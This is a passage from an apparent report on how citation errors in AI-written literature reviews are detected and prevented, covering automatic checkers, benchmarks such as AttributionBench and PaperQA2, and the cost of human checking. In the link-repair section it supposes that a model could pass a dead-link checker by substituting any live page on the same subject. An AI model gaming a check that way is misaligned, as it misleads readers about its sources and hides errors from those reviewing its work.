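Human reviewers get tired, stop searching when they think they have enough, and often want to reach a particular conclusion. Software can apply the same written criteria to the first record and the ten-thousandth. If the extra studies that otto-SR found belong in the reviews, it also corrected omissions by experts.

Automation also makes frequent updates less work. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a test on a living review, one that is updated as new studies appear. The model kept every study that ended up in the review while cutting screening work by about 80%. A team that updated its review every month could also remove a retracted paper within weeks.

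If many reviewers use the same tool, they could all make the same error instead of different ones. Twenty teams reviewing a topic by hand will probably miss different papers, and readers can compare the results. But if all 20 use a tool that favours well-known authors and mainstream theories, their reviews will tend to agree, and readers may take the agreement as confirmation.

The tools are not always consistent either. Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question twice, and the rating of the answer changed in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus. A new draft also takes only minutes, so a user who dislikes a review's conclusion can keep asking until they get one they prefer.

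Automation seems most likely to reduce bias where a protocol leaves little to decide, as in screening against written criteria, where pairs of human reviewers also provide a clear standard of comparison. It is more likely to add bias where the reviewer has to choose the question, decide which studies are comparable or explain why they disagree. Most tests so far have not covered those decisions. A system that found all ten breathing trials and extracted every number correctly would still have to choose between an average of 0.4 points and one of 3.0.

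## How automatic checkers work and how far to trust them

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) put the pace of human checking at about 15 claim-citation pairs an hour. At that rate, a review with 200 pairs would take more than 13 hours. Automatic checkers are much faster, and most of them work in four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims and note which source each one cites.
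2. Fetch the source and find the passages closest in meaning to the claim.
3. Ask a model whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score for each reference or for the whole text.

Samsonau's sciwrite-lint, which uses models that run on the researcher's own computer, is a fairly complete example. It confirms that each reference exists, looks for a free copy in 14 open-access sources, and checks that it downloaded the right paper. It then divides that paper into sections and gives the model only those closest to the claim. If the model finds no support, the software picks out specific sentences, matches them against the paper's text, and queries the model again. A manuscript with 50 references takes about 800 calls to the model and up to 30 minutes.

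### Where each step fails

A claim can lose its meaning when the software separates it from the surrounding text. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 existing tests and discarded about 42% of the examples because a model judged them ambiguous or impossible to check on their own. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" was. In AttributionBench, giving GPT-3.5 the rest of the answer along with the claim did not improve its verdicts and sometimes made them worse. Newer models may well make better use of the context.

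The software may also fetch the wrong passage or nothing at all. Samsonau's typical manuscript has 50 references, and the software can download the full text of only 30. It can confirm that the other 20 papers exist, but not that they support the claims. It still gives each of these references a starting score of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for one whose full text it has, and a user could easily mistake 0.7 for partial support. Even when the download succeeds, the model may not receive the whole text. Onweller and colleagues' judge, for example, may have seen only the start of each source.

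A judge that has only the abstract tends to reject good citations. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recognise correct citations in computer science papers. The model never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 17% of the correct ones when given the abstract and 36% when given the full text. Some of the citations counted as correct may have been wrong, but even the 17% error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine would explain only a small part of these rejections. Choi and colleagues attribute them to the model's limited knowledge of specialised fields, since a small difference in terminology could be enough for it to reject a citation.

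A model may overlook a qualifier even when it is given the right passage. The AttributionBench team examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds of them, the model missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or failed to draw an inference that a person would make. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an extract, so the test may be at fault in those cases.

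An automatic checker's final score can hide how few statements it checked. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, an AI reviewer that picks out at most ten key statements that rely on other papers, plus up to three that look suspicious, and compares each with the cited paper. A clean result therefore covers at most 13 statements, in a paper that may cite a hundred works.

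### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

Many checkers count a claim as supported if the source entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is true. For example, the invented finding "The drug lowered blood pressure in 60 men over eight weeks" entails "The drug lowered blood pressure", because leaving details out of a true report of a past event does not make it false. Readers may nevertheless take the shorter sentence to cover women and longer treatment. The finding also entails "The drug may lower blood pressure", so a strict entailment test would pass a summary that made the finding sound less certain than it was.

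Models that learned entailment from human examples don't follow strict logic, so they may catch some of these changes. But a yes-or-no check scores a slightly loose paraphrase the same as an exact one. To detect a lost hedge, it is better to ask the judge directly which of two texts is more certain, as Belem and colleagues did.

Entailment checks also don't measure the quality of the source. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script may support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. The study's annotators therefore saw all the passages the system had retrieved, including those it did not cite. They marked which citations to delete or add, gave a reason, and rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. Of their decisions, 67.8% were to keep a citation, 11.3% were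 to add missing evidence, and 6.9% were to delete a misleading citation. Their ratings agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77).

An automatic version of this method, based on GPT-4o, correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of single statements, compared with 0.41 for an older entailment measure. Some of the gain probably comes from the stronger model, since another GPT-4o measure reached 0.61. Annotators could give misleading, redundant, missing or untrustworthy sources as reasons for their ratings, but none of the reasons was specifically about scope or certainty. A checker for literature reviews would need to assess scope and certainty separately.

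### Older scores and newer ones

AttributionBench combined seven earlier datasets into one in which half the claims were supported and half were not. In February 2024, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored about 80% on macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two kinds of claim. On questions written by experts about their own fields, the closest match to a literature review, no model scored above 62%.

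By June 2025, Seo and colleagues had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 86.0% on a different collection, and OpenAI's o1 did best overall when the prompt included worked examples. Much of the apparent progress came from cleaning up the test. Of its 1,749 items, 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous, including one that depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, Claude's score rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, while MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth.

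The clean-up may have favoured the large models. The researchers reviewed an item only if at least one of four LLMs disagreed with its label and three LLM judges approved of the reasoning for the disagreement. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the test. The researchers left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may judge items similarly, while a specialised model like MiniCheck may not.

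Related tests measure whether a system can find the source of a claim, which is a different skill from judging whether a source supports the claim. For *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) took 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers, each with one citation removed, and asked models to name the missing paper. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task with 299 newer passages.

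| Published | System | Test | Correct paper found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, no search | CiteME | 18.5% |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o with search and reading | CiteME | 35.3% |
| July 2024 | Human experts, two-minute limit | CiteME | 69.7% |
| October 2025 | CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | CiteME | 68.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini with search | 299 newer passages | 63.7% |
| September 2026 | Gemma 4 31B with search | 299 newer passages | 72.0% |

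CiteGuard's score is close to the human score, but a higher score is possible. When Press and colleagues had more experts answer the same questions, at least one of the two people who tried a question got it right in 93% of cases. The excerpts were also unusually hard for models, because the researchers had removed 124 that GPT-4o could answer from memory.

The newer passages are easier in one respect, because Choi's team kept only those whose source turned up in a search for words from the passage. Submitting the top result of a fixed search gave the right source 35.5% of the time. The 72.0% therefore isn't evidence that systems have overtaken people. The test also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

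A checker's answer may also be good even if it differs from the author's citation. CiteGuard with the model Kimi-K2 found the original paper for 59.7% of the CiteME excerpts, but in 71.6% of cases it suggested a paper that human annotators considered appropriate.

### Five checkers, one set of answers

The choice of checker can change a system's score several-fold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The team also tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

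| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

None of the five checkers rejected more than about 18% of all the citations in the AI-written answers, although the error rates in this table imply that the four stricter ones would reject at least half of the supported citations there. The labelled claims must have been much harder to match to their sources, perhaps because AI-written answers stay closer to the retrieved text. So a checker's error rate on one kind of writing is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

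The three checkers that give graded scores were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones. They flag citations at different rates largely because they use different score cutoffs. Their agreement on which citations to flag was also low, at 0.27 to 0.30. If two checkers each flagged 100 citations, an agreement of 0.30 would mean that only 30 were on both lists.

Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote among such checkers would not help, because the vote still isn't calibrated against human judgement. They instead use human labels to set the threshold for flagging a citation. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations. The checker scores each one for apparent support, and the user sets the threshold at the 90th-lowest score. Flagging every new citation at or below that threshold should catch at least 90% of the unsupported ones on average. This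 works only if the new unsupported citations resemble the original 99, and it doesn't limit how many sound citations the checker flags.

### Numbers that exist but belong to something else

A number can appear in the right source and still be wrong, because it describes something else there. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. They tried to trace 211 reported results to the files the agents had saved, and found 53 that lacked support. Six of these were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that such mismatches made up about four in five of the unsupported results.

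One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure came from the baseline that the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as the running time of one step, in seconds. A checker that simply searched the files for each value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The researchers built a stricter checker that checks where a number came from. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on the matching result in the files, then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if the wording matches closely enough and matches better than it does for every altered version. People could trace 78 of the 85 results it certified (92%), but it certified only about a quarter of all the claims.

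Most of the results the checker did not certify were sound. People could trace 57% of them in the final test sample and 72% in the earlier one. An editor who read "not verified" as "false" would therefore wrongly accuse more authors than they caught. The checker often failed because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match in wording, or because a different entry in the files matched better.

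Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, was too lenient. It recognised 95% of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the stricter checker accepted seven. Of the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both checkers accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An editor could therefore accept the results that both approve and have a person check the rest.

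The numbers came from the agents' own experiments, but the same mistake can occur in a literature review. A figure in a cited trial may belong to the control group, or to an earlier study that the trial's authors mention, as apparently happened with Williams-Hoffman's paper. Published papers seldom come with labelled result files, so the checker would have to be adapted considerably.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had two LLM judges assess the integrity of 30 of the agents' papers. GPT-6 Astra passed 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each judge gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun, so repeating the test with only one of them would not have revealed the disagreement. The judges ran in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement.

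### Errors planted in real papers

With natural errors, nobody knows how many a checker has missed. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They published the results in November 2026. Ninety of the errors misreported a cited paper, and an LLM wrote them at three levels:

- Subtle: a cited result of 14.3% became 16.5%.
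- Clear: a result about dark matter lost the words "for several leptonic channels", which extended it from certain particle reactions to all of them.
- Blatant: a cited upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons became a lower bound.

Twelve AI reviewers then examined the papers. Some were models given only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and others had nearly a thousand lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted citation errors that each of seven reviewers caught. Most figures have a margin of error of about 9 to 14 percentage points.

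| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11.1% | 26.7% |

Skepthical did best in astrophysics, probably because its software always downloads the cited papers. Claude Code had access to the same papers but did not retrieve any. Retrieval mattered less in machine learning, where general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. The models' built-in knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seems to have been better. A review of an obscure topic is more like the astrophysics test, so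 its checker should be required to open the sources.

Citation errors were harder to catch than most other errors. By comparison, Skepthical found 80.0% of the numerical errors in astrophysics. If a paper had ten citation errors like the ones tested, an author could correct every one that the best reviewer found and still publish four or five.

For most of the reviewers, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the unaltered papers were clearly false. This figure leaves out complaints that were merely doubtful. It also can't be compared directly with the false-alarm rates for reference checkers, because it is a share of the problems reported, while those rates are shares of sound references wrongly flagged.

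Zubeldia and colleagues built both Skepthical and the test, though they froze Skepthical's public version before choosing the papers. A panel of LLMs decided whether each review had caught an error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. The AI reviewers date from the first half of 2026, so the newest models may do better.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Samsonau reports that sciwrite-lint caught 98.5% of the errors planted in 30 other papers. The 60% result came from a test with different errors, so comparing the two figures does not show which checker is better.

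### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators who report a support rate should also say how many pairs they checked and how they chose them. If ten of 100 randomly chosen pairs fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If 50 of 500 fail, the range narrows to about 7.5% to 13%. These ranges are too narrow when errors cluster in a few texts, as they did in the SourceCheckup data. One hundred pairs from 50 reviews are therefore more informative than 100 pairs from two.

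Evaluators should also record whether they had the full text of each source, only the abstract, or nothing. Suppose they sample 100 pairs, can't obtain the source for 40, and find six failures among the other 60. Reporting a failure rate of 6% would count the missing sources as passes, and reporting 46% would count them as failures. The evaluators should instead report six failures, 54 passes and 40 unchecked pairs.

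Serious errors should be counted separately, as they are in the studies of human authors. A wrong defibrillator dose and a slightly misreported sample size are both failures, but only the wrong dose is likely to hurt a patient.

At least two people should label a sample of claims independently, and the evaluators should report how often the checker agrees with them, separately for supported and unsupported claims. If 95% of claims are supported, a checker that approves everything will agree with people 95% of the time without catching any errors.

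Human labels can also help correct the checker's overall rate. In an invented example, a checker flags 18% of the pairs in a set of reviews. On a labelled sample from the same reviews, it flags 80% of the unsupported pairs and 10% of the supported ones. If *p* is the true share of unsupported pairs, then 0.18 = 0.80*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 11%. A checker that makes too many mistakes to be relied on for any single pair can still give a useful estimate for the whole set.

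Each kind of error needs its own score, because raters need different material to detect it.

| Question | What raters need | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Catalogue records | Works not found, and works not checked |
| Does it support the claim? | The full source | Claims supported, partly supported, contradicted, absent or unchecked |
| Does the author hold the view? | The argument around the passage | Views reversed, misassigned or stated as fact |
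| Is the scope the same? | The population, period, dose and outcome | Claims broadened, and claims narrowed |
| Is the certainty the same? | Both wordings, side by side | Claims made more certain, and less certain |
| Does the review reflect the evidence? | An independent search for studies | Missing studies, and whether they change the conclusion |

Averaging these into one number would be a mistake, since a system could then make up for overstated findings with a flawless reference list.

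## Designing systems that tie each statement to a passage

A review is easier to check if the system that wrote it recorded which passage each sentence came from. A system can choose that passage before, during or after writing the sentence, and the timing affects which errors get through.

### After, during or before writing

Suppose a user asks whether a breathing exercise lowers blood pressure. A system that adds citations after writing drafts the whole answer first. Software then splits the draft into sentences, searches for the passage closest in meaning to each one, and attaches it. The references exist because they come from a search, but the search favors passages that agree with the draft. For the sentence "The exercise lowers blood pressure", it will tend to return trials that found a drop and leave out those that found none.

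The software also has to identify which sentences need a source. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no citation, one, or several. On the original data it was right 70.6% of the time, no better than answering "one" every time. After the researchers relabelled the sentences by hand, it reached 95.7%, compared with 84% for always answering "one".

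In retrieval-augmented generation, the model usually cites sources as it writes. The system numbers the retrieved documents, and the model adds these numbers to its answer. The model may attach the wrong number, omit one, or include a fact from its training data rather than from the documents.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order:

1. The model copies out the relevant words from the documents. Software looks for each extract in the originals and discards any it can't find.
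2. The model sorts the extracts into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, and that group becomes the sentence's citation.

The study compared this method with ALCE, a standard way of citing while writing, using an early version of Google's Gemini. It also tested a variant that plans and writes in a single step. It used an automatic entailment check to assess whether the cited passages supported the statements.

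| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Sentences without a citation | Cited text per sentence (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Cite while writing | 88.7% | 3.4% | 844 |
| News summaries | Select first | 79.5% | 0% | 93 |
| News summaries | Select first, one-step variant | 72.8% | 1.5% | 75 |
| Answers to questions | Cite while writing | 49.8% | 26.9% | 2,153 |
| Answers to questions | Select first | 78.7% | 0% | 65 |
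| Answers to questions | Select first, one-step variant | 89.3% | 0% | 48 |

Selecting passages before writing did much better on answering questions, which is closer to what a literature review does. It did worse on news summaries, but there the other method cited nine times as much text per sentence. A longer citation is more likely to contain the support somewhere, but the reader has to find it. Slobodkin and colleagues report that their shorter citations cut fact-checking effort by more than half.

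In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version, in which software extracts the most important sentences and GPT-3.5 rewrites them as a paragraph. Analysts found full support for more of these sentences than of those GPT-3.5 wrote from the whole document. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the extracts because, on one dataset, analysts saw three candidate sentences from an extract of typically about five, which made the right one easy to find.

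Users may find a system's output less useful when it stays close to the source. B and colleagues cite Worledge and colleagues' study of systems ranging from search engines, which show extracts, to chatbots, which write freely. Towards the chatbot end, users rated the output up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half and checking took up to three times as long.

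| When the system picks the passage | Errors it mostly prevents | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| After writing | Fabricated references | Claims from memory, and sources chosen because they agree |
| While writing | Fabricated references | Wrong or missing citations, and facts from memory mixed with facts from the source |
| Before writing | Fabricated references, uncited sentences, and citations too long to check | Extracts taken out of context, loose paraphrase, and relevant passages that the model never selected |

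### OpenScholar

OpenScholar answers research questions with cited passages. It adds citations as it writes, then searches for any that are missing. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions built it and ran the main tests. *Nature* has accepted the paper on it, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), but the figures below are from the preprint, Asai, He and colleagues' *OpenScholar* (2024).

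The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks. It takes the 100 blocks closest in meaning to the question and adds results from a keyword search and a web search. A second model then re-ranks the candidates by reading each one together with the question, which is slower but more accurate than processing the two separately. The system keeps at most three blocks per paper. It also gives extra weight to highly cited papers, which probably strengthens the bias towards well-known work.

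The writing model drafts an answer from the top ten blocks, then writes up to three comments on its own draft. If it notes a gap in these comments, it searches again before revising. Finally, it adds citations from the retrieved passages to claims that need them but have none.

Asai and colleagues removed these steps one at a time and scored the answers to 100 computer science questions. The scores below, out of 100, combine citation precision and recall.

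| Version | With GPT-4o | With a small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| No re-ranking | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| No comments on the draft | 31.0 | 50.2 |
| No final citation check | 30.6 | 44.0 |

Re-ranking had the largest effect. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o, but the small model's citations were slightly better without it. Even the full system scored below 50, though Asai and colleagues consider the measure too strict because it fails a sentence whose support is in an adjacent citation.

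They emphasise that the small-model version beat PaperQA2, a rival system, on correctness (51.1 to 45.6). But PaperQA2 matched it on citations in computer science and beat it in biomedicine (56.7 to 50.8), even though PaperQA2 had no access to paywalled papers in this test.

Sixteen experts compared OpenScholar's answers with ones that scientists had spent about an hour writing. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a small model. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long, but when GPT-4o shortened 50 of them to roughly the length of the human ones, the experts still preferred the shortened answers or declared a tie in 75% of cases.

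These preferences are weak evidence of whether the citations were right. The experts spent about five minutes on each evaluation, enough to check one claim against its citation at the usual pace of 15 an hour. In a sample of their written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations.

### PaperQA2

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built the agent PaperQA2 and designed the tests that Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) report in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. The agent can search for papers, follow citations to and from useful ones, and search again if it finds too little. It ranks the passages it collects, and a model then summarises each of the top 30 in relation to the question and scores its relevance.

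PaperQA2 summarises passages from papers and bases its final answer on the best summaries rather than on the passages themselves. This lets it process far more text, but an error in a summary can end up in the answer with a citation to a real paper. The summarising step raised accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo but lowered it with weaker models.

The main test had 248 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail found in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered some of them. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned money for correct answers. They and PaperQA2 could both decline to answer.

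| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Human experts | 92 | 68 | 24 |

The "superhuman" result refers to the share of given answers that were right, which was 85.2% for PaperQA2 and 73.8% for the experts. PaperQA2 did not answer more questions correctly than the experts, but it was better at declining questions it could not answer. This is useful in a literature review, provided the system shows the reader what it left out.

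FutureHouse also had PaperQA2 write encyclopaedia articles about 240 human genes. Experts who did not know the source of each statement graded 375 statements from these articles and from the matching Wikipedia pages. Among statements with a citation, the sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is a fairly easy standard to beat, but PaperQA2's failure rate of about 14% is also close to the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas found in medical journals. About half of its unsupported statements were reasoning errors, such as claiming more than a result supports, and most of the others had the wrong citation.

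PaperQA2 was less reliable at deciding whether papers contradict each other. Experts who saw the same passages, but not its reasoning, agreed with its verdicts on 60% of claims and with one another on 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident.

### Later tests

Ai2 later tested both organisations' tools on long answers to computer science questions in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). OpenScholar's small model scored 58.0 out of 100. Two FutureHouse agents, Crow and Falcon, scored 81.1 and 77.6, and a simple general-purpose agent running GPT-5 scored 79.8. Elicit, SciSpace and Ai2's own Scholar QA scored highest, at about 85 to 88.

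Ai2 helped build OpenScholar and based this test on an earlier OpenScholar test, so the comparison isn't independent, though its results don't favour OpenScholar. Bragg and colleagues attribute the top three systems' lead to their citation scores. Specialised designs therefore still seemed to help with citations after general models had caught up in other ways. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may have closed the gap in citations too.

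*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), from another group, tested open-source systems, AI search tools and OpenAI's DeepResearch, and none exceeded 19% across all its metrics. Nobody outside the two organisations appears to have repeated either expert evaluation.

### Repairing links

Some errors are easier to fix in a finished draft. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch released a tool that tests whether a cited web address opens (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). If it doesn't, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A copy means that the page once existed, while the lack of one suggests that the model invented the address. Rao and colleagues let three models use the tool to correct their own answers to 435 questions.

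| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the figures in the "after" column are probably too low. Many publishers block automated visits, and when the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, about 11% failed. At that rate, GPT-5.1 would have another two broken links per hundred. The paper also gives a figure of 1.8% for invented links in GPT-5.1's final answers, which is inconsistent with 0.6%.

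The model also has to act on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for 14 rounds.

The tool doesn't test whether the linked page supports the claim, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live page on the same subject. That would leave the reader worse off, because a dead link is at least a sign that something is wrong.

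### Repairing statements

When a source doesn't support a sentence, an editor can look for a better source, narrow the sentence to what the passage says, or delete it. OpenScholar's final check adds sources, and it improved the citation scores of both versions.

How well deletion works depends on the accuracy of the checker that flags statements. Suppose a review has 100 cited statements, 85 of them supported. If an editor deleted everything that GPT-4o rejected, at the error rates Goo and colleagues measured, about 40 statements would remain. About 97% of those would be supported, but 46 supported statements would have been deleted. With the most lenient checker in that study, 83 statements would remain and 92% would be supported. The losses would probably be smaller in practice, since the claims in that test were unusually hard to match to their sources.

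Narrowing a statement keeps more of its content. For example, "The drug is safe and effective" could become "The drug lowered blood sugar more than placebo did", which a reader can still use. But narrowing takes more work, because the editor has to identify which part of the sentence failed.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tried to prevent unsupported statements in clinical trial summaries by giving the models more evidence. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. The models then repeated the task with ten related research abstracts added to each prompt. The share of sentences that an automatic checker counted as supported by the trial record rose by 1.3 percentage points. With so many summaries, the gain is statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much to a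 reader.

A better score from the automatic checker may not mean fewer unsupported claims. One annotator graded 51 of the original summaries and found unsupported claims to be the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The checker's main score had almost no correlation with those grades (−0.06). Nobody graded the new summaries by hand, so the study can't show whether adding abstracts reduced unsupported claims.

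### Features that help a reader check

An exact quotation is the most useful addition to a citation, because software can instantly confirm that the words are in the source. A link should open at the passage, or at least give the page. The reader also needs to see the surrounding paragraph, since a quotation alone may not show whose claim it is.

Systems should label statements that are based only on a paper's abstract. OpenScholar's web search, for instance, retrieves the full text of open-access papers but only the abstracts of others, so two sentences in the same answer can look equally well supported even when only one is based on a full paper.

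Structured fields make omissions visible. The template below for the dulaglutide trial is filled in only from the trial's conclusion as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text read | The trial's conclusion, quoted in another paper |
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, some also taking metformin or basal insulin |
| Treatment | Dulaglutide, 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, injected weekly |
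| Comparison | Placebo |
| Period | 26 weeks |
| Outcomes | Better blood sugar control than placebo; no effect on BMI |
| Effect size | Not in the text read |
| Uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | Not in the text read |
| Side effects | Not in the text read |
| Whose claim | The trial's authors, reporting their own result |
| Supporting words | "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" |

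LLaMA's summary called the drug "safe", and the blank beside side effects shows at once that nothing in the text read supports the word.

Giving a model a set of fields to work from isn't enough to keep it to the evidence. Williams gave models seven fields from each trial's record, including the number of participants, the treatments and the results, and told them to use nothing else, but they still added other claims. No field was specifically for side effects, even though the summaries were supposed to cover risks. It might work better to make the model link every phrase to a completed field and have software reject unlinked phrases, but that needs testing. The fields also have to be accurate, and models are poor at extracting some of them, especially limitations.

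### Errors that no passage link can remove

An exact quotation can misrepresent an author's view if it comes from an objection the author is answering, as in the invented paper by Okafor on lying. Selecting passages before writing could make this mistake more likely. To save space, Slobodkin and colleagues cut each document off after its last selected extract. If the model selected the objection and nothing after it, the writing step would not receive the author's reply. Keeping the next few paragraphs would help, as would adding a field that records whose claim each passage states.

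A quotation can also come from a retracted paper or one that overclaims. The link to the passage still works in both cases, so the system has to compare the claim with the paper's own results and check separately for retractions.

Links also cannot show whether a review has weighed its evidence properly. A review could provide exact quotations and completed templates for all ten breathing trials and still count them instead of weighing them. If the search had missed the three large ones, no broken link or empty field would reveal it.

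Some true statements, such as "No trial has followed patients for more than a year", have no passage to link to. A system that deletes every statement it can't link would delete this one, even though it may be the most important sentence in a review. Its evidence is the search itself, so the system should attach the databases, the search terms, the search date, and a list of the trials found with the follow-up time of each.

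## Human checking, disclosure and responsibility

Some errors get past automatic checkers and passage links, so people have to catch them. There is little evidence on how well people do this. Most studies measure whether readers trust a text or can tell who wrote it, which is easier than measuring whether they notice its mistakes.

### Whether readers notice

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT to 69 people who knew the field. Each abstract came in three versions: the human-written original, one that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and an edit of the original by the same model. The researchers told about half of the participants which version they were reading and asked the others to guess.

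Participants guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce with three options. They thought AI had written or edited 56% of the human-written abstracts, but only 39% of the fully AI-written ones. One participant credited an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". Punishing people for prose that sounds like AI would therefore be unfair and ineffective.

When participants saw all three versions together, they chose the edited one 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This preference came from participants who knew which version was which, while those who had to guess had no significant preference. Readers may therefore have liked the idea of human writing edited by AI more than the result. Akpinar and colleagues state that the edited abstracts did best on clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, but in their table these abstracts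 come last on conciseness in both groups.

Participants did not have the papers, so they could not notice when an abstract misreported one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that measured whether readers open the citations in an AI-written review, or how many planted errors they catch. The nearest evidence is about authors. Tay cites *GhostCite* (2026), which surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% copied references in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists, without checking them. The risk depends on whether the record came from a library catalogue or a chatbot.

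A better experiment would give researchers a cited review in their own field with several kinds of planted error, then record which sources they opened and how long they took. The timings would be as useful as the error counts, because checking takes a lot of time.

### The cost of checking 150 citations

AttributionBench puts the pace of human checking at 15 claim-citation pairs an hour, or four minutes each. At that pace, 150 citations take ten hours. But a careful checker also has to find the passage in a long paper, read the argument around it, and compare scope and certainty. If we assume ten minutes per citation, the total is 25 hours, or more than three working days.

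Software can confirm that most of the references exist. Tay ran 100 references from two AI research tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automatic checker. It matched 93 and flagged the other seven, but all seven turned out to be real. At that rate, a person would have to look up ten or eleven of the 150 references.

Most of the 25 hours is spent reading, and checking only a sample of citations can reduce that. If 15 of the 150 citations do not support their sentences and the author has time to check 50, a random 50 would include about five of the 15. If the author first picks out the 30 riskiest citations, and these include nine of the 15, checking those 30 and a random 20 of the other 120 would find all nine and, on average, one of the remaining six.

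| Plan | Citations checked | Time at ten minutes each | Failures found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 150 | 25 hours | 15 |
| Random sample | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 5 |
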